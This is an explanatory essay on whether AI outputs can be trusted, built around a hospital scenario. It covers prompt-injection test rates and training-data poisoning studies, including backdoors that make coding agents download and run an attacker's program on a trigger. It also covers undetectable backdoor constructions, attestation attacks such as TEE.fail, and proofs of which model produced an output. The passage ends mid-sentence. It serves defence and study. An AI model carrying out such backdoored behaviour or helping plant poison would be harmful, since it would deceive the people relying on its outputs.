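The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser-agent scenarios, presumably with safeguards on. Even if the hospital's own pages were a random draw from the same kind of scenario, 129 tests without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of 2.3%. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

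Most of these tests count an attack as successful only when the agent takes an action the attacker wanted. They would therefore count a brief that gave the competitor's story too much weight as a success for the defence.

### Why the SQL comparison fails

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 against treating prompt injection like the database attacks that parameterised queries prevent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explains that a language model has no built-in separation of commands and data for programmers to enforce. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In older software, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix such a program, but David C argues that they can only reduce the risk with a language model.

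He therefore advises developers to use ordinary code to limit what the system can do, instead of relying on keeping malicious text away from the model. He endorses a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This is very close to Biba's low-water mark. Marking data as data is worth doing because it makes attacks harder, but blocking known phrases does little, since attackers can always rephrase. He warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He says a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

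David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries. This would help reveal someone who experiments on the hospital's own system, but not a competitor who practised elsewhere and posted only the version that worked.

### Testing again after every change

Clark and Wilson required firms to certify a procedure again after every change to its program. Each new version of a model is a large change of this kind. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 reports that attacks in a browser without safeguards had success rates of 31.5% against Opus 4.8, 29.7% against Mythos 5, 3.7% against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. If a hospital had switched from Sonnet 5 to the more capable Mythos 5, it would have moved to a model on which these attacks succeeded about thirty times as often.

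Those figures are for extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Turning this setting on nearly doubled the rate for Opus 4.8, which was 17.8% without it.

A proof that a payroll program is correct holds until the code or the rules change, but a test result for a language model can become outdated even if the model stays the same, as Argon's did when the swarm got a better model. The hospital would therefore have to repeat its tests periodically even if it never upgraded.

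The hospital could run its 3,000 reports again, although someone would have to check 3,000 new summaries. Repeating the strongest attacks is harder because most researchers, fearing misuse, don't release their code or attacking models. Kurakin and colleagues found only one open-source adaptive attacker they could reproduce. That attacker succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with its usual protections, while a version of their own succeeded in 6, with at most 25 attempts per scenario. For stronger attacks, the hospital would mostly depend on the results that developers choose to publish.

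## Where the model itself came from: training data and weights

Someone who influenced a model's training can plant behaviour that no published test triggers. Clark and Wilson proposed using a certified procedure to handle untrusted data. If that procedure is a language model, certifying it requires examining its training data, because its behaviour comes from enormous amounts of text, much of it copied from the open web. Under Biba's low-water mark, a model whose training data included a single anonymous forum post would be untrusted before it processed any of the ten reports.

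Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, it learns from smaller, more carefully chosen data to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can poison the training data by planting harmful text in either collection. The aim may be to create a general bias, such as unfavourable answers about one pump manufacturer, or a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

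### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens, and was meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

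The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter models. The team saw no successful attack with 100 documents.

Producing gibberish is easy for a model to learn, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

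Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a more harmful behaviour and followed it through the whole training process. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. One trigger was a string of rare symbols, which the attacker would have to put where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at that company might type in an ordinary request. These are the percentages of prompts on which the agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts:

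| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 13.1 | 51.9 | 92.7 |
| Rare symbols | 2.1 | 4.0 | 10.5 |

The poisoned documents behind these figures looked like commit messages, manuals and forum answers that stated the rule in plain prose. Documents that showed an agent obeying the trigger were much less effective, reaching only 3.2% with the file path at the largest size. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so testing their abilities would not have revealed the poisoning.

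When the team reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare symbols worked on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% for the same model at the full dose. Souly and colleagues' attack was much more effective with only 250 documents. The comparison rests on single training runs, but it suggests that 250 is not a general threshold and that the number needed depends on what the model has to learn. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poison changes during training as well as with its size.

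### Getting poison into the training set

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues argued that outsiders could realistically poison web-scale training sets. Some published datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and change the content it serves. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could affect up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of a typical pretraining set (cited by Souly and colleagues).

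Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a route open to almost anyone, the comment section. They looked for comments on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found them on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages and ran the tools that developers use to prepare training data. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed all the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training set is therefore

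$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to place 250 comments. Most of those pages have no comment section, which the attacker can see in advance. If the attacker tries only crawled pages with comments, about 6,300 attempts should be enough, though some sites require a login or block automated posting.

But the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments are not equivalent to 250 of those documents.

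Graf and colleagues also tested a kind of poison that the pump's competitor might use. They trained models on short questions and answers that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Airbus and Boeing, then measured how often the models preferred that company in new comparisons. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised that rate from 52.5% to 71.5%. Clean post-training reduced the gap between the poisoned model and a clean one from 19 points to 2.6. Larger models lost more of the bias than smaller ones.

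Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which backdoors survived post-training better in larger models. One possible reason is that ordinary post-training data never contains the trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the backdoor, whereas a general preference affects many answers. The form of the poison may also matter, since Graf and colleagues used sample questions and answers, and the effect of Hu and colleagues' sample conversations faded too. Both teams trained models much smaller than those a hospital would use.

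*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that attacks have already happened outside the laboratory. It says that in 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, and that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on this text, which later helped users get past the model's safety rules.

### Why filters miss it

A filter for training data has to be extremely accurate if a few hundred poisoned documents can do damage. If it catches 99.9% of them, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must plant 250,000. In Banerjee and Aarne's example of a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, those 250,000 documents would be only about 0.0003% of the text. The example assumes that 250 documents would be enough at this scale, which nobody has tested, and that the filter never discards good text, though a strict filter would discard a lot.

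Some poisoned training data contains nothing a filter can recognise. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told the model Gemma-3 to love the United Kingdom and to answer some 52,000 ordinary questions concisely. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the country, which left text such as "59°" in reply to a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. After training on the remaining answers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom in about half of its replies to questions about its favourites. Models trained on similar answers, produced without the instruction to love the United Kingdom, almost never did.

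The team tested 11 defences that work on the data. One gave another model a full description of the attack and had it look for poisoned answers. That model found fewer than 6% of them, and GPT-4.1 still named the country 56% of the time. Having a different model paraphrase every answer reduced this only to 44%. The most successful defence, a classifier trained on samples of the actual poison, stopped the attack for one of four targets, but no real defender would have those samples.

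This attack is less practical for an outsider than the others. In the main experiments every answer was poisoned, and the effect depended on the share of samples that were poisoned, not on how many there were. So a company that sells training data could use the attack, but a competitor who posts comments could not.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A hospital might pay an outside firm to train a classifier that sorts device reports into "fault" and "no fault". *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest firm could deliver a classifier with a backdoor that the hospital has no feasible way to detect.

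Let $h$ be the classifier that honest training would produce, with outputs $+1$ and $-1$. The firm instead delivers $\tilde h$ and keeps a secret key. With the key it can turn any input $x$ into a slightly different input $x'$ that gets the opposite answer:

$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x).$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell $\tilde h$ from $h$. The paper gives two kinds of construction, which hide the backdoor from different inspectors.

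The first method works for any model and uses digital signatures. The firm adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid signature and, if it does, changes the model's answer. An inspector who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the change. This method does not guarantee that the change stays hidden from an inspector who can read the weights.

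The second withstands an inspector who has the weights and the training data, but it applies to a simpler type of classifier. This type adds up many waves of the form

$$\varphi_i(x) = \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big),$$

where $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ multiplies the entries of $g_i$ and $x$ in pairs and adds the results. The program picks $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random, and training sets only how much each wave counts. A dishonest firm picks each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is close to a whole number plus one half, where $k$ is the secret key. Adding $k$ to the input then moves every wave by half a cycle, which reverses its sign and so reverses the answer. To anyone without $k$, the chosen numbers look like honest random ones. Telling them apart efficiently would mean solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible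 because it is as hard as certain problems about lattices.

The theorem supports much weaker conclusions about language models than its title might suggest. The second construction covers only this one method, and a similar one covers networks with a single hidden layer. A language model has dozens of layers, and training adjusts all of them. The theorem doesn't imply that ordinary models contain backdoors, or that every planted backdoor is hard to find. It also applies only when the attacker carries out the training.

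In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that an attacker who can only poison data cannot achieve the same secrecy. A backdoor needs a rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If a model can learn that rule from the attacker's labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it by running the same training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

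The proof assumes that the attacker's information enters only through the labels, and that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, which a hospital that suspects nothing does not have. Kaneko accepts that these examples may be hard to obtain and that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

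The hospital might be able to disable a backdoor it cannot detect. Goldwasser and colleagues consider doing this with a form of randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input. The hospital has to know roughly how much the attacker can change the input, and an attacker who knows about the noise can prepare a larger change.

In text, the trigger may be a part of the user's request, such as a file path. Hu and colleagues point out that removing such paths from the input makes the agent less useful.

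More training is another option, with mixed results. Training on clean data weakened the language switch in Souly and colleagues' study and most of the bias in Graf and colleagues' study, but it barely affected the file-path backdoor in Hu and colleagues' study. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature backdoors can be built to withstand further training.

The alternative is to question the finished model. Draganov and colleagues tried several audits on a model they had trained to admire Ronald Reagan. Petri, an automated auditor that interviews a model at length, gave it scores close to those of a clean model. Direct questions about its favourite things aroused suspicion in every evaluation, but also in 30% of evaluations of the clean model. These questions worked much less well on a model whose bias appeared only after a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne expect more from methods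 that examine a model's weights and internal activity, though they warn that attackers can design backdoors to evade these too.

For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command before it runs, because the attack has to end in a command, whatever triggered it. This check would not catch a biased purchasing brief, which contains no command to block.

### Records of how a model was made

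Developers can also document a model's history, much as content credentials document a photograph's.

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | Which files went into the training set, and where and when the developer got them | Whether any of them contained poison |
| Signed weights | These weights are the ones the signer released | How the signer made them |
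| Build attestation | A named system states that it produced these weights from this code and data | Whether the statement is true |
| Proof of training | This code and data really did produce these weights | Whether the data was harmful |

**Data lineage.** Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the web address and date of every item, every filter applied, and which model wrote any model-generated text. If someone later discovers a poisoned website, the developer can find out which models were trained on it. Like Clark and Wilson's log, the records must be append-only.

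The Open Source Security Foundation has a project for signing models. The publisher's software hashes every file of the model and signs the list of hashes, so a hospital can check its download. Banerjee and Aarne also want companies that run models to periodically check the weights in use against the reference hashes. This check is impossible during training because the weights change at every step.

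Software companies already sign **build attestations**, which are statements about how they build their programs. The in-toto framework provides a format for stating which inputs a step took and which outputs it produced, each identified by its hash. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard an attestation would be to fake. At its higher levels, the build platform signs the attestation, so a single dishonest programmer cannot invent one. For a model, the build is the training run, and the hospital would still have to trust the platform to report it truthfully.

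**Proofs of training.** An auditor could repeat the training and compare the weights instead of relying on anyone's word. This would take as much computing power as the original training, and repeated runs often differ slightly because rounding varies with the order of calculations. To reduce the computation, the developer could save snapshots of the weights so that the auditor can repeat only a few stretches. For a model with 4 billion parameters at two bytes each, a snapshot fills 8 gigabytes, so saving one at each of 100,000 steps would take 800 terabytes. Banerjee and Aarne call for research on more efficient records and on training runs that others can repeat exactly.

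A developer can use cryptography to prove that a model was trained correctly, and an auditor can check the proof without repeating the training. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues judged that producing such a proof would take the developer considerably more computation than the training itself. They also noted that the proof must cover the random numbers used in training, because their second backdoor tampers only with those numbers and uses the correct data and program. The auditor could supply the numbers, or several parties could generate them together.

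All four records could be complete and accurate for Hu and colleagues' poisoned models. The team training them could list every document, sign the weights, attest to the training run and let an auditor repeat it. The agent would still run the attacker's program when the file path appeared in its input, because the poison was part of the declared data.

### Trusting trust

Programmers met a similar problem long before language models. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* described a compiler that inserts a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this, so Thompson made the compiler also recognise its own source code and insert both pieces of malicious code into the new compiler. He could then delete them from the source, and every later version compiled this way would still contain the backdoor,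 although nobody could find it by reading the source.

David A. Wheeler's reply, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from an unrelated source:

1. The second compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source code. The result is a new compiler that should behave as the source says, although its machine code may differ from the suspect's.
2. The new compiler compiles the same source code again.
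3. The tester compares the final result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The two binaries are identical if the suspect compiler was built faithfully from its own source code. They differ if it contains Thompson's tricks, unless the second compiler contains the same ones. A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source, which people can then check for harmful code.

Raghavan and Schneier's essay on the blog Schneier on Security compares AI agents to Thompson's compiler because a poisoned conversation produces a poisoned summary that the agent reads later. Models that write training data for other models are a closer parallel. A biased model can pass its bias to a model trained on its output, even when the text looks harmless, as Gemma-3 did to GPT-4.1. The essay also claims that fine-tuning preserves backdoors, which is true of only some backdoors.

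Wheeler's method applies only partly to models. Training data and code take the place of source code, and a second laboratory could repeat the training on its own machines. If the weights matched, the hospital would know that the model came from the declared data. But Wheeler's last step is to read the source, and nobody can read trillions of tokens. Even someone who read them all would see nothing odd in an answer like "59°".

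Passing the data through an unrelated model doesn't remove the poisoning either. When Draganov and colleagues had another model paraphrase the poisoned answers, most of the bias survived. The second compiler, by contrast, removes Thompson's tricks because it translates only what is in the source code.

The hospital could instead compare briefs written by models from different developers, which Banerjee and Aarne suggest as a safeguard for governments. This might expose a backdoor planted by an employee at one company. It would be less useful against poisoned data from the open web, because developers train on many of the same pages. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in one major open training set and all of those in two others, according to Graf and colleagues, so models from different developers could have learned the same false story about the pump.

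## Proving which model produced an output

Tests of a model and records of its training help the hospital only if that model writes the brief. A hospital that rents a model from a provider receives only text. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could secretly save money: sending the request to a smaller model, storing the weights less precisely, cutting off part of the input, or returning an old answer to a similar request. A signature on the weights lets the hospital check a file it downloads, but doesn't show that anyone used that file to answer a particular request.

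Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim that a provider would have to prove as

$$y = F(W, x, r).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt (including the ten reports), $W$ is the model's weights, and $y$ is the brief. $F$ is the exact calculation that produces $y$ from $x$, $W$ and a random seed $r$. The seed is needed because models often pick words partly at random, and the provider must not be free to choose it. The provider fixes $W$ in advance by publishing a commitment, which is a short value, much like a hash, that the provider cannot later match to different weights.

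If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment from them. For a closed model, the commitment shows only that the provider uses the same weights every time.

### A cropped photograph

This kind of claim is easier to prove for a fixed program. Suppose the trade magazine's signed photograph of the pump also shows a patient's chart, and the designer crops the chart out. The camera's signature isn't valid for the cropped image, and if an editing program signs it instead, readers have to trust that program. The magazine could publish the original so that anyone could repeat the crop, but this would reveal the chart.

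A zero-knowledge proof solves this problem by proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data. Let $z$ be the original photograph, $h$ the signed hash, $c$ the declared crop and $y$ the published image. The magazine proves that it knows some $z$ for which

$$H(z) = h \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{crop}_c(z) = y.$$

A reader's software checks the camera's signature on $h$ and then the proof, without receiving $z$. The VerITAS system does this for C2PA-signed photographs and simple edits such as cropping and resizing, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) argues that VerITAS needs a lot of computing power and bandwidth, and proposes a less demanding kind of signature that allows only cropping.

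In an earlier system, *ZK-IMG* (2022), the slowest edit to a high-definition image took 82 seconds to prove and 8.1 milliseconds to verify. Verifying a proof was sometimes faster than repeating the edit. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) applies such proofs to the manifest, so that a photographer can prove that a picture was taken within a certain distance of a public place without giving the coordinates.

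The record is now unbroken from the camera to the reader, because cropping has an exact definition. The record doesn't show that the crop was fair, since the designer could have cropped out the loose cable that explains why the pump's alarm is flashing. The proof also relies on the camera's signature, so it would have been valid for the composite picture that Nikon's camera signed.

### Hardware attestation

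Language models are much larger than a cropping program, and showing which one ran takes the least computation if we trust the hardware. The server runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the machine whose memory the processor encrypts, so even the server's operator should be unable to read or change it. The server then shows which model ran through attestation, which takes three steps.

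1. As the server starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and stores the hashes in protected hardware. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
2. The processor signs a report of the measurements with a secret key. The manufacturer's certificate shows that this key belongs to a genuine chip.
3. The client checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved software. If they match, it sends its request, encrypted so that only this server can read it.

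Attestation shows which software started. It also shows which model ran, but only if that software checks the hash of the weights when it loads them.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone, is a large deployment of this kind. It began in 2024 on Apple's own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the system was extended to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics processors. Apple publishes the software for inspection, and its devices trust only software that Apple has approved. The main purpose is privacy, but a device can also use the same reports to identify the software that will handle its request.

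Attestation adds little computation because the model runs much as it normally would. But the client has to trust the chip makers' keys and firmware and assume that nobody has tampered with the server.

That last assumption looks weak. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published the TEE.fail attack. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the traffic. The device costs less than $1,000 to build from ordinary parts, according to The Hacker News (2025). Intel's and AMD's memory encryption is deterministic, so repeated values can produce repeated patterns in the traffic. The researchers used these patterns to extract secret keys, including attestation keys from fully updated machines. With those attestation keys, an attacker could also defeat the attestation of NVIDIA's graphics processors and run AI programs without any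 protection. Two similar attacks on an older type of memory, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared a few weeks earlier. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix for TEE.fail.

SecurityWeek points out that the attack requires physical access. That is a serious obstacle for a criminal who wants the hospital's data, but not for a provider who wants to deceive the hospital about which model ran, because the provider has the server in its own building. With an extracted key, the provider could run a cheap model on an unprotected machine and sign a report naming the expensive one.

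In Apple's design, attestation for the most important components depends on at least two sources of trust from independent vendors, so one stolen key should not be enough to forge it. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google server in the system. The ledger's reliability depends on the people who maintain it, and checking their work falls partly to auditors. Apple (2026) has published a report, with Ernst & Young, on its controls over the system that provisions Private Cloud Compute.

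Software can also change the machine in ways that the measurements miss. SoftwareSeni's company blog post *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple’s OS 27* describes a flaw in one of the first programs to run when an Apple server starts. The flaw, which Apple has since fixed, let an attacker write files with full privileges during start-up. The post claims that attestation did not cover this gap.

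### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A provider can avoid relying on hardware by proving mathematically that $y = F(W,x,r)$, as the magazine did for its crop. The provider must commit to the weights and then translate the network into arithmetic that a proof system can handle.

Language models normally use floating-point numbers, which computers round at every step. Proof systems use whole numbers, usually remainders after division by a prime $p$. Sable therefore replaces the model with an integer version in which every rounding follows a fixed rule, and in which tables of precomputed values stand in for the more complicated functions. Its prime is

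$$p = 2^{31} - 2^{24} + 1 \approx 2.13 \text{ billion}.$$

Working with remainders makes fraud possible, because 5 and $5+p$ have the same remainder when divided by $p$. An equation can hold for the remainders but be false for the numbers themselves. To prevent this, Sable has to prove limits on the size of every intermediate value. Solberg built two forgeries that exploited such equations. One of the forgeries changed every word that a small test model generated. Sable rejects both, but would have accepted them if certain limits had been slightly looser.

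The provider then has to convince the hospital that billions of multiplications are correct without the hospital repeating them. The proof system expresses the computation as polynomials and compares them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ in one variable agree on at most $d$ points, so if the point comes from a set of size $N$, a false claim passes with probability at most

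$$\frac{d}{N}.$$

Most of Sable's random points come from a set of about $2^{124}$. Solberg calculates an error of $2^{-103}$ by adding up all the ways a cheat could get lucky and accounting for some extra computation each attempt requires. The program derives the points by hashing the earlier parts of the proof, so the provider can't choose convenient ones and the hospital doesn't have to take part.

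Proving times have fallen quickly since the 2024 system zkLLM. Solberg gives the figures below, except VerInf's, which come from Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

| System | Model | Tokens | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | 803 seconds |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,000 | 14.3 hours |
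| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 requests of 1,024 | 223 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 16,384 | 397.5 seconds |

FlashProve and Sable each needed only one graphics processor. FlashProve can handle Maverick because the model uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for any one token. Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and released it in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). A commitment to the weights takes 39 minutes to make and can be used for about 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and a customer can check it in 21 seconds on a single processor thread. Sable's proofs for Qwen2.5 are larger, at 135 to 346 mebibytes, and take 19 to 40 seconds to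 check. A zkLLM proof for a model with 7 billion parameters is much smaller, at 183 kilobytes, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

Proving which model produced an output still takes far more computing time than running the model. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software does to read the same text. Proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its own integer model, or about 90 times as long as running a fast conventional version. That may be acceptable for a decision about buying pumps. Ten reports of several hundred tokens each would exceed FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens, but they would fit in Sable's longest proof, which costs 28 cents.

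By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token of the reply, while a Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the rule for when to stop. FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token, but by a looser standard. Solberg notes that FlashProve accepts a reply that someone has cut short. A provider could therefore stop the brief just before the technician's warning, and the proof would pass. FlashProve hides the weights, but Sable would leak a closed model's weights after roughly 20,000 proofs, so for now Sable suits only open models.

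Both systems prove the output of the integer model, which differs slightly from the model companies normally serve. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 ordinary replies with the integer model's first choice of token at each position, and no reply matched at every position. A provider that wants proofs therefore has to serve the integer model to its customers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. On MMLU, a broad exam for language models, it scores 81.8%, compared with 83.2% for the original.

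The customer no longer has to trust a chip maker, but still has to trust that the software implements the mathematics correctly. Anthropic used the proof assistant Lean to verify FlashProve's protocol, but Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the program people run all match.

### Proving only a sample

Song's system lets the provider keep its ordinary floating-point model. The provider commits to a record of the whole computation, then proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct, allowing for normal rounding. If a share $\sigma$ of the computation is wrong, $k$ random samples all miss it with probability $(1-\sigma)^k$. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $k = 105$, this is $2^{-105}$. A provider that made $2^{64}$ attempts would have only about a $2^{-41}$ chance of avoiding detection even once.

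At this setting of $\sigma$, the guarantee does not cover a provider that skips just under half of the computation on every request. Lowering $\sigma$ to 0.1 narrows this gap but raises the number of samples from 105 to 691 and makes proving take about 6.6 times as long. Song argues that common ways of saving money, such as switching models, corrupt far more than half of the computation. The evidence is still preliminary. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, and Song has not yet finished the argument that the fastest version does not leak secret information.

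*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* goes further and reveals only the values along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, and each part of the proof then takes a fraction of a millisecond to produce, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof of the same model. A single check gives much weaker assurance than a zkLLM proof, so the method best suits an auditor who can make many checks and penalise a provider that fails one.

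### Running the model again

The hospital, or an auditor it trusts, could also run the model again with the same prompt and compare the results. Checking an answer is faster than generating it, because the model generates tokens one at a time but can process a finished answer all at once.

An honest provider's answer may not match the auditor's. One reason is the random choice of tokens, which the auditor can reproduce if the provider shares the seed. The other is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the software and on how many other customers' requests they are handling. The resulting differences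 are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and every later token is then based on different text.

*TOPLOC* (2025) deals with this by comparing the network's internal values instead of its words. The provider stores a compact fingerprint of those values, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The auditor recomputes the values and accepts small differences. In tests with changed models, prompts and numerical precision, TOPLOC detected every change and raised no false alarms. As with the hospital's 3,000 clean summaries, that result puts an upper bound on the error rate but doesn't prove it is zero.

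*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes TOPLOC in use. The project trained a reasoning model with the help of strangers' computers, rewarding the owners for valid work and penalizing them for invalid work. The audits ran up to 100 times faster than the original generation, and checking only a random sample of the work could save more computation. If each check is reliable, 30 random checks have about a 96% chance of catching a provider that cheats on one request in ten.

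*DiFR* (2025) treats the comparison as a statistical test between two explanations. Either the provider followed the agreed specification and the differences are harmless numerical noise, or it deviated, for example by using other weights, lower precision or different sampling settings. The auditor runs the model over the prompt and the answer, scores how far the answer differs from what the specification predicts, and sets a threshold for flagging it. A stricter threshold catches more cheating but also flags more answers from honest providers. If it flagged 1% of honest answers, an auditor who checked 1,000 of them would expect ten false flags, so it would be unwise to cancel a contract over a single flag.

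An integer model such as Sable's removes the rounding problem, since the same inputs always give the same answer. The auditor could then require an exact match.

Whichever model the provider uses, the auditor needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed. Song points out that customers of closed models have only their own part of the prompt. The hospital could use an outside auditor with access to the weights, but would then have to trust that auditor. For an open model, any organisation with suitable hardware could do the audit.

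### A valid proof of a slanted brief

Suppose the provider proves every brief, and the competitor's planted post leads the model to open one with a fault that doesn't exist. The proof is still valid, because the weights $W$ are the committed ones, the prompt $x$ contains all ten reports, and the brief $y$ is exactly what $F$ computes from them. It shows only that the named model, and not a cheaper substitute, wrote the slanted brief. A proof would be just as valid for a model with poisoned training data. Song explicitly says that FlashProve-Next does not prove the truth of anything that outside tools supply to the model.

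All three methods help satisfy Clark and Wilson's enforcement rule E1, under which only certified procedures may change protected records. They don't certify the procedure, but they make certification more useful, because an evaluator can tie its test results to a commitment, and the hospital can then confirm that the model writing its briefs is the one the evaluator tested.

A proof can also help narrow down the cause of a bad brief. If the technician's warning is missing from the brief, the hospital can check whether it was in the input $x$ that the proof covers. If it was, the model left it out, and the provider didn't remove it from the input.

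## Checking each output instead of the procedure

The hospital could check each brief as it arrives, because it can't tell whether a brief is right from knowing which model wrote it, and nobody can certify the model for every possible input. For some tasks, a program called a certifying algorithm can supply evidence along with its answer, and a much smaller program can test that evidence.

### Answers that come with evidence

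Suppose an untrusted program claims that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, meaning the largest whole number that divides both. It also supplies two more numbers, 4 and −5. A checker then does three pieces of arithmetic:

$$252 = 14\cdot 18,\qquad 198 = 11\cdot 18,\qquad 4\cdot 252 - 5\cdot 198 = 1008 - 990 = 18.$$

The first two show that 18 divides both numbers. The third shows that no larger number does, because any number that divides 252 and 198 must also divide $4\cdot 252 - 5\cdot 198$, which is 18.

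The program can find 4 and −5 by Euclid's method of repeated division. Dividing 252 by 198 leaves 54, dividing 198 by 54 leaves 36, and dividing 54 by 36 leaves 18, which divides 36 exactly. Substituting $36 = 198 - 3\cdot 54$ and then $54 = 252 - 198$ into $18 = 54 - 36$ gives $18 = 4\cdot 252 - 5\cdot 198$. The checker doesn't use any of these steps, so it would accept the same numbers if the program had guessed them.

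A checker that tested only the divisions would also accept 9, which divides both numbers but isn't their greatest common divisor. The third test rejects 9 because 18 divides every whole-number combination of 252 and 198, so no combination can equal 9.

In general, let $V(x,y,w)$ be the checker's verdict on an input $x$, an answer $y$ and evidence $w$. The checker is sound if

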